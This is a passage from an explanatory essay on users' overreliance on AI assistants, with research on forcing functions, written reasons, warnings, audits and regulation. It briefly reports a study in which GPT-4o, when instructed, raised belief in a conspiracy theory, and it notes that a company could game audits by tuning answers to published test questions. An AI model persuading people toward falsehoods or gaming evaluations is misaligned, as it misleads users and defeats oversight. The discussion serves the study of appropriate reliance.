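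Ordinary assistants may have some of MAI-DxO's accuracy. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But a patient at home can't order a scan and may not know which symptoms to mention. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, models that did very well alone gave members of the public little help.

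Rejecting right answers also does harm, and the undetected error rate, U, doesn't count it. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors using only their usual resources. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Part of that gap may come from the researchers' carefully written prompts, but some doctors probably also kept their own diagnosis when GPT-4 gave a better one.

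People may be especially likely to reject good advice after seeing a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human. A user who catches one error and then ignores everything the assistant says could end up making far more mistakes.

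### Accuracy on the question being asked

An assistant's average accuracy may be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Suppose the 1,000 questions include 900 routine ones, on which the assistant is right 99% of the time, and 100 unusual ones, on which it is right 59% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. If the user is right 70% of the time on both kinds, they will be right in about 62% of disagreements over the unusual questions, so they should trust their own answer on those.

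To take advantage of this, the user must know which questions are difficult for the assistant. People were poor at judging that in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Questions that are hard for an assistant are often hard for people as well. The clearest exceptions are about things the user knows first-hand, such as what their landlord said last week. For anything else, an outside source is safer than the user's own judgement, and the user can consult one without knowing whether the question is unusual.

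In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay credited jointly to three AI tools, Stein accepts that not checking can be efficient but worries that ordinary users often lack the knowledge to notice errors. A doctor can usually see that a recommendation is implausible, whereas a small business owner may not understand the formulas an assistant has put in a spreadsheet.

That is a good reason to distrust the assistant's answer, but an equally good reason for the owner not to rewrite the formulas unaided. The owner can test the spreadsheet on last year's accounts, ask an accountant, or accept the risk if little depends on the result.

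### Checking as a public good

An assistant's track record is known only because somebody checked its answers. If every user relied on a 95% accuracy figure and stopped checking, nobody would find out if accuracy fell to 85% on questions where wrong answers don't become obvious later.

Hardwig's case for deference also depends on other people's checks. He thinks bias and bad faith matter less among experts, because their colleagues can test their arguments and will detect both. Laypeople can't test the arguments themselves, so they benefit from other people's checks. Not everything has to be checked, since scientists usually repeat an experiment only if it is important and something about it looks wrong.

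Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without contributing, and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. A check that leads to a correction is a public good. Suppose 1,000 tenants like the one in the earlier example ask the same question and all get the same answer, which has a 2% chance of being wrong. A check costs £2 and saves each tenant only £1.60 on average, so none of them checks. But if one tenant checked and told the others, that £2 check would save the group £1,600 on average.

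If all the tenants checked, they would spend £2,000 to save £1,600. It would be better to leave checking to specialists, such as consumer organisations, fact-checkers and regulators. A tenants' charity could spend £200 on a lawyer who was more likely to find the error, and the tenants as a group would still be much better off.

This is a strong reply to the worry that people check too little, but it doesn't work for every question. Assistants can give different answers to different users, so a specialist may never see the wrong one. Corrections also come too late for users who have already acted on a wrong answer. And when a tenant asks about an unusual lease, no specialist has checked what the assistant said. Specialists can tell people how far to trust an assistant on a type of question, but they can seldom tell them whether a particular answer is right.

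Somebody also has to pay the specialists. If everyone relies on audits and nobody funds them, there will be too few audits, for the same reason that there were too few checks. The specialists would also have to keep the skills and outside sources they need to work without the assistant.

### Deferring to a source with interests of its own

Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer if an expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. When experts are divided and a layperson can't tell which experts are better, Hardwig recommends suspending belief if possible.

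Bias can be impossible to see in any single case. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Someone who read one favourable report couldn't have told whether its funding had influenced it, but could have found out who paid for it and looked for another report.

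Users can treat assistants in the same way. It is reasonable to accept an assistant's answer about how long to boil rice, but to check other sources about the developer's subscriptions, its competitors or laws that would regulate it. This rule fails when the developer's interest in an answer is hidden, as with undisclosed advertising.

An assistant's past accuracy also doesn't guarantee that it will stay accurate, because whoever controls it can change its instructions. In a 2026 follow-up to the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a theory that people were unsure about. GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. People who were right to listen to the chatbot in the earlier experiments could therefore have been misled if it had been given the opposite instructions.

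Human advisers can have conflicts of interest too, so refusing to trust an assistant isn't always safer. A saver who ignores ChatGPT and goes to an adviser paid on commission may get worse advice. An official guide or an adviser who charges a flat fee would be a better check.

### Calculators, search engines and satnavs

People have had similar fears about earlier tools, and some proved exaggerated. In 2003, Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of calculators in schools and found that using them didn't hinder students' mathematical skills. Skills improved when students used calculators in both lessons and tests.

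Search engines raised fears that they would weaken memory. Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported in 2011 that people remembered less of what they typed when they expected a computer to save it. Other researchers later failed to replicate one of the paper's experiments. Even if the effect is real, someone who remembers where to find a fact can still look it up.

The calculator is the best example of a tool that people can reasonably rely on without checking. It almost never makes an arithmetic error, so users lose almost nothing by not repeating its sums. Most mistakes come from pressing the wrong key, and people don't always notice those. In 2019 Mark LaCour and colleagues programmed an on-screen calculator to give some wrong answers, and college students often accepted them. Students who were better with numbers more often reported being suspicious. So people were uncritical of calculators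 too, but this did little harm because calculators are so reliable.

An AI assistant makes more mistakes than a calculator, and people also ask it about subjects on which others may want to influence them. A search engine is a closer comparison, since it returns false pages as well as true ones and can favour some sites over others. But a traditional results page shows several sources by different people, who may contradict one another, while an assistant usually combines its sources into one answer.

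Stein compares assistants with early satnavs, which were usually right but occasionally sent drivers down dead ends or into lakes. The maps improved, and drivers learned when to question the directions because a wrong turning soon became obvious. Users of assistants get equally quick feedback when code crashes, but a wrong answer about history may never cause a problem that reveals the mistake.

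## What restores checking

When no later problem exposes a wrong answer, something else has to prompt the user to check it. Designers have tried to raise the checking rate, v, by slowing users down or warning them, and the catch rate, d, by showing them evidence. Auditors, regulators and researchers can also do some of the checking for users.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think about a decision before they can accept advice. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs for AI advice, using data from 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75% of the time.

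With the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. With the forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs.

| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Ordinary AI advice | AI advice with forcing |
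|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing wrong advice, and it barely changed accuracy across all meals. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain when it was wrong. People seem to have relied less on the AI without getting much better at telling when it was wrong.

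People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, though they too preferred the ordinary designs.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three forcing designs reduced the bias caused by AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* found no earlier test of forcing as a defence against manipulation in a long conversation.

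In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. The researchers had planted errors in some of the plans, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to imagine what would happen if an important step changed, and some had to do both.

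The paper's summary says that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But it did significantly better only than the "what if" exercise, which led to more overreliance than any other condition, including no exercise. Its difference from doing no exercise could have been due to chance. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks even linked looking for assumptions to less accurate feedback. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, although this didn't clearly reduce overreliance. Users' opinions are therefore a poor guide to whether a design helps them catch errors.

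### Asking for a written reason

Better evidence comes from a randomised trial in a university data science course. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had students write a short research proposal and gave each of them eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four of the suggestions were sound, and the rest contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with false references. The main comparison covered 129 students. All had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, but only half had to write a brief reason.

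Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the other students. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, but that difference could have been due to chance. Requiring reasons therefore helped students tell good advice from bad, which Buçinca's designs did not do.

Making people decide on each suggestion separately doesn't seem to have helped by itself. About 31% of students who did this without giving reasons accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of a third group that could accept everything at once, as in many commercial tools.

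The reasons students gave were often weak. They defended flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable", and some pasted the same words several times. Many rejected the invented theory only because it didn't suit their argument, and only 14 of those who rejected it questioned whether it was true. Students who already knew the research were better able to recognise that the theory was invented. Requiring a reason makes people use what they already know, but it doesn't teach them the subject.

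Among students who didn't accept everything, writing reasons also raised the median time for all eight decisions from about two minutes to about five, or roughly 22 more seconds per suggestion. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the error rate. The table assumes that students would accept the same shares of flawed suggestions at any error rate.

| Share of suggestions that are flawed | Flawed suggestions accepted per 1,000, without reasons | With reasons | Extra time for each error avoided |
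|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 325 | 205 | About 3 minutes |
| 5% | 32.5 | 20.5 | About 30 minutes |

Written reasons suit important decisions better than everyday questions, because half an hour is a short time to spend avoiding a wrong drug dose but a long time to spend avoiding a clumsy sentence. The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from having to reason, because asking for a reason slows people down and hints that some suggestions may be bad. The activity didn't count towards students' grades, so they had little incentive to try hard.

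### Warnings and expressions of doubt

Most assistants display a general notice that they can make mistakes. Because it appears with every answer, it doesn't help users decide which answers to check, so they are partly right to learn to ignore it. All of Tao's students saw such a notice, but those who didn't have to write reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions. Liao and Sundar also found that a warning icon alone didn't reduce trust in false health answers.

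In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people about short passages on finance, medicine and AI, some with disclaimers. Moving the disclaimer or bolding it made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. Some took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the passage more. The survey is weak evidence because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for passages without one, barely below the ratings for passages that had one.

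More specific warnings might work better. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that sends each ChatGPT or Claude answer to another model for review, usually one from a different company. If the reviewing model finds a problem, such as an unsupported factual claim or flattery, a small label appears below the answer. Forty-five frequent chatbot users had the extension for two weeks, with its warnings hidden in the first week and shown in the second.

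Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants said the extension had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour in the chats changed much less. After a flagged answer, they asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 8.7% of the time when the warnings were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible. That increase could have been due to chance. The researchers counted only messages to the chatbot, so they would have missed anyone who checked an answer on another website.

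Some participants trusted answers more when the extension found no problem, although the reviewing model can miss mistakes or make the same ones. Participants also reported fewer checks of every kind during the week with visible warnings, but only the drop in seeking other viewpoints was statistically clear. One said afterwards, "Without it, I sometimes don't think to check." People can therefore come to depend on the warning system too. However, 26 participants later said they verified answers more than before the study. The study had no comparison group, so other changes between the two weeks may have affected the results.

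The extension flagged about 44% of answers in the second week. If 5% of answers contained a serious factual error and the extension flagged all of them, only about one warning in nine would point to such an error. The extension also checks for other problems, so the remaining warnings wouldn't all be false alarms. But someone who cares mainly about facts would soon find most warnings unhelpful.

Warnings are much more useful if they are rare and appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. The tenant in the earlier example has an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time. A wrong answer costs £100, and a check costs £2 and catches 80% of errors. Suppose the assistant marks one answer in ten as doubtful, and those answers include half of all its errors.

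| Answers the tenant checks | Undetected error rate | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | £2.00 |
| All | 0.4% | £2.40 |
| One in ten, chosen at random | 1.84% | £2.04 |
| The one in ten marked as doubtful | 1.2% | £1.40 |

Well-placed warnings reduce the tenant's losses by almost a third, while warnings placed at random leave the tenant slightly worse off than no warnings. Warnings help only if the assistant is more likely to express doubt when it is wrong, and even then the tenant accepts errors in the answers it didn't mark.

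*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing.

In an experiment with 400 people, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of encouraging caution. Participants answered law school logic questions and estimated how many beans or sweets were in a jar, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. Some got a disclaimer with the advice, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and others got the reasoning without the final answer.

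These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but mostly by reducing reliance on all advice. The disclaimer improved people's judgement about when to rely on the advice, but only on the logic questions. Withholding the answer made people better at sticking to their own correct answers but took considerably more time. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance. One problem is that it usually marks words where the model's choice was uncertain, which can happen when two synonyms fit equally well, even if the fact is certain.

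*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a systematic review, found no consistent benefit from attempts to improve appropriate reliance. It reported positive effects in seven cases, negative effects in five and no effect in six.

### Making errors easier to see

Getting someone to check achieves little if the check doesn't reveal the error. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on claims, such as one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone could open two documents the AI had used, which were listed beside its verdict. Some also got a written explanation of the verdict, and others got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

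The kind of explanation made no clear difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts or how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decision 68% of the time, more often than anything else. About 83% of people without a written explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. An explanation can therefore take the place of reading the evidence, even when the evidence is one click away.

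Participants still used 36% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73% of the right ones. Because every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. But 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, which is far more checking than researchers usually see when people have to follow links. Putting the documents beside the verdict probably encouraged this checking, although participants were also doing a paid task that asked them to judge the AI.

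A source link is most useful if it leads to the exact sentence that supports a claim. Someone who has to search a 40-page guideline for a dose may give up, but comparing the dose in the answer with the one in a linked sentence takes seconds. Such links make checking easier and raise d, much as highlighting a route did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. A simple program could also confirm that the quoted sentence appears on the page, which would rule out invented quotations. A person would still have to judge whether the sentence supports the claim, whether the next sentence qualifies it and whether the source is any good.

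Even perfect quotations don't reveal what an answer leaves out. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for food scientists that shows the evidence before the answer, so that people can form a view first. If someone asked an earlier version why spinach is good for gout, it would look up gout but fail to recognise spinach as a search term. The user could discover this only by noticing that spinach was missing from a table. Six researchers who tried the newer system traced some errors to their origin, but they had no way to verify information that was missing from both the system's evidence and their own knowledge.

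An assistant can also ask questions instead of giving its verdict. In a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, 204 people judged whether arguments were logically sound. They recognised flawed arguments more accurately when an AI asked about the reasoning than when it told them the answer and explained it. The MIT study of news judgements also provides some evidence for questioning, but it is only correlational because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a chatbot that asked questions instead of giving answers.

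Users still need an independent check when an assistant asks them questions instead of giving answers. A mistaken assistant may ask about the wrong part of an argument, and someone who wants to steer users could have it ask only about the weaknesses of one side. Questions also work better for a student who wants to learn than for a tenant who just needs to know the notice period.

### Planting errors on purpose

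People are worse at spotting things they rarely encounter. Airports deal with this by having software insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. When a screener marks one, the software reveals that it was a test. This gives screeners practice and shows their managers how many of these weapons they miss. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with many targets and feedback helped people find more targets when these became rare again.

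An employer could do something similar with an AI assistant's work. Suppose a law firm plants 200 false citations in drafts over a year, and its lawyers catch 120 of them. This 60% catch rate is a direct estimate of v × d, which is otherwise hard to measure because nobody knows about the errors that people missed. If 2% of the assistant's own citations are wrong, the firm can estimate that about 0.8% are wrong and go undetected.

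If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the firm will overestimate how careful its lawyers are, and the lawyers will practise finding the wrong kind of mistake. The firm should also plant omissions, such as leaving out a later ruling that overturned a case.

Planted errors would be much riskier in an ordinary chatbot. Airport screeners learn about the test before the bag moves on, and a law firm can remove false citations before a document leaves the office. A chatbot user might read a wrong dose and close the window before the correction appears. Some users would also come to doubt correct answers. An optional practice mode would avoid most of these problems, though it would probably attract people who were already careful. Schools and training courses are more promising settings. Tao's trial was part of a class exercise, and the students later discussed how to judge AI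 feedback.

### Checks by auditors, users and researchers

An outside auditor can run hundreds of tests that ordinary users can't, asking an assistant the same questions every month and publishing the results. The EBU and BBC's study of news answers and Full Fact's ten-week test are examples. Repeated audits can reveal that an assistant has become worse on a subject or has started leaning in one direction, even if no single user could notice.

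An audit needs many questions to detect small changes. Suppose an assistant's error rate on benefits law doubles from 5% to 10%. An audit with 100 questions before the change and 100 different ones afterwards would miss the difference about three times out of four. With 1,000 questions each time, it would nearly always detect the difference.

Even a large audit can miss errors. The auditor's questions may be clearer than the ones people really ask, and the auditor's account lacks the history that could change a real user's answers. A company could also recognise published test questions and improve only those answers. Auditors can reduce these problems by keeping some questions secret, copying the wording of real users and testing through ordinary accounts. They also have to look for facts the answers leave out, which takes longer than marking false statements.

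Public error reporting can find problems that no auditor thought to test. One model is the schemes that doctors and patients use to report suspected side effects of drugs. One report of a chatbot giving a wrong dose may be an isolated mistake, but 50 similar reports suggest a fault. The main weakness is that people report only the errors they notice, so reports will miss most of the errors that users accept, unless those errors later cause trouble. Reports alone also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people asked the same question and got a correct answer.

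Reporting errors would be more valuable if companies then corrected them for everyone affected. An AI company that stores conversations could find the users who got a particular wrong answer and send them a correction, whereas a newspaper can't tell who believed a mistaken article. This would work best for clear factual errors, and users would have to accept the company searching their conversations.

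Researchers with access to conversation logs could check a random sample of real answers, including ones nobody complained about, to estimate the error rate and see whether users challenged the wrong answers. But logs don't show whether users later checked an answer elsewhere, such as by phoning a pharmacist, or what they ended up believing. Conversations also contain medical and personal details, so researchers usually have to work with filtered data or let a program do the reading. If the company that runs the assistant selects the data, its choices can affect the result.

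The EU's Digital Services Act is already a partial model. It lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but it covers an AI assistant only if the European Commission has designated the service as one of these.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has required organisations that supply AI systems or use them professionally to take steps to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The Act also requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those that help to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. The people who oversee these systems must be able to understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by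 name.

The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it. In 2026 the European Parliament and national governments backed new dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission also proposed replacing organisations' literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. The EU's data protection authorities said organisations should keep theirs.

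Neither duty does much for someone at home who asks ChatGPT about a lease. The literacy duty covers people who use AI for an organisation, and a general chatbot answering a tenant's question isn't normally a high-risk system. An employer might meet the literacy duty with a training course that doesn't change how often staff check answers. The oversight duty could have more effect if regulators asked for evidence that overseers catch errors, such as results from planted-error tests, instead of only confirming that somebody has the power to intervene.

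### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, addresses several causes of unnoticed errors. It tells models to express uncertainty when it matters and not to flatter users. It also says they shouldn't steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by emphasizing facts selectively or leaving out relevant ones. An October 2025 revision added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

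Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. The constitution also says Claude should protect people's ability to reason for themselves. It compares relying on AI with relying on a good doctor or encyclopaedia, which is reasonable if the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it were not.

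That last condition is close to the idea of appropriate reliance, but these documents state aims and report no results. An assistant could follow them in most conversations and still leave users accepting nearly all of its wrong answers. Neither document sets a target for how many errors users should catch.

Training on users' ratings can also work against these aims, because people may rate harmful conversations highly, as in the Claude.ai study. To show progress, a developer could randomly vary an assistant's design and report how often users catch errors and how often they reject correct answers. Asking users whether they feel in control wouldn't be enough, because people influenced by biased writing assistants also felt in control.

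### Why companies may not want friction

Many measures that make people check also make an assistant more tiring to use. An analysis of more than 100 studies, described in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Buçinca and colleagues expected users to resist systems with forcing functions. A company that made everyone wait 30 seconds for an answer would probably lose some users to a rival.

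The browser extension avoided this problem by being easy to ignore. On average, participants rated their likelihood of recommending it 8.4 out of 10, and most said it didn't disrupt their work much. But it had no clear effect on what they did after a warning. The researchers paid participants up to $105, so the study doesn't show how many people would install and keep such a tool without payment.

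Companies have some commercial reasons to care about overreliance. Microsoft (2024) warned in a review of about 50 papers that relying on AI too much or too little can lead people to abandon a product. A customer who loses money because of a wrong answer may cancel their subscription. But these reasons apply only to errors that users discover and blame on the assistant. They give little protection against a false belief about history or a subtle slant in favour of the company's products.

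Business customers have more reason to accept friction because they can be liable for mistakes, as Air Canada was when its chatbot misled a passenger. A hospital can require staff to give a reason before they follow an AI's recommendation, even if they dislike doing so. Individual users are more likely to accept friction that appears only when a lot is at stake. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective designs only in the small share of cases where they are expected to improve the decision, but the system must then be able to predict those cases well.

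Making checks easier conflicts less with commercial interests than making answers harder to accept. Showing the supporting sentence beside an answer saves users time and gives them no reason to leave the assistant. But even fewer people would then visit the websites that published the evidence, which could weaken those sites over time.
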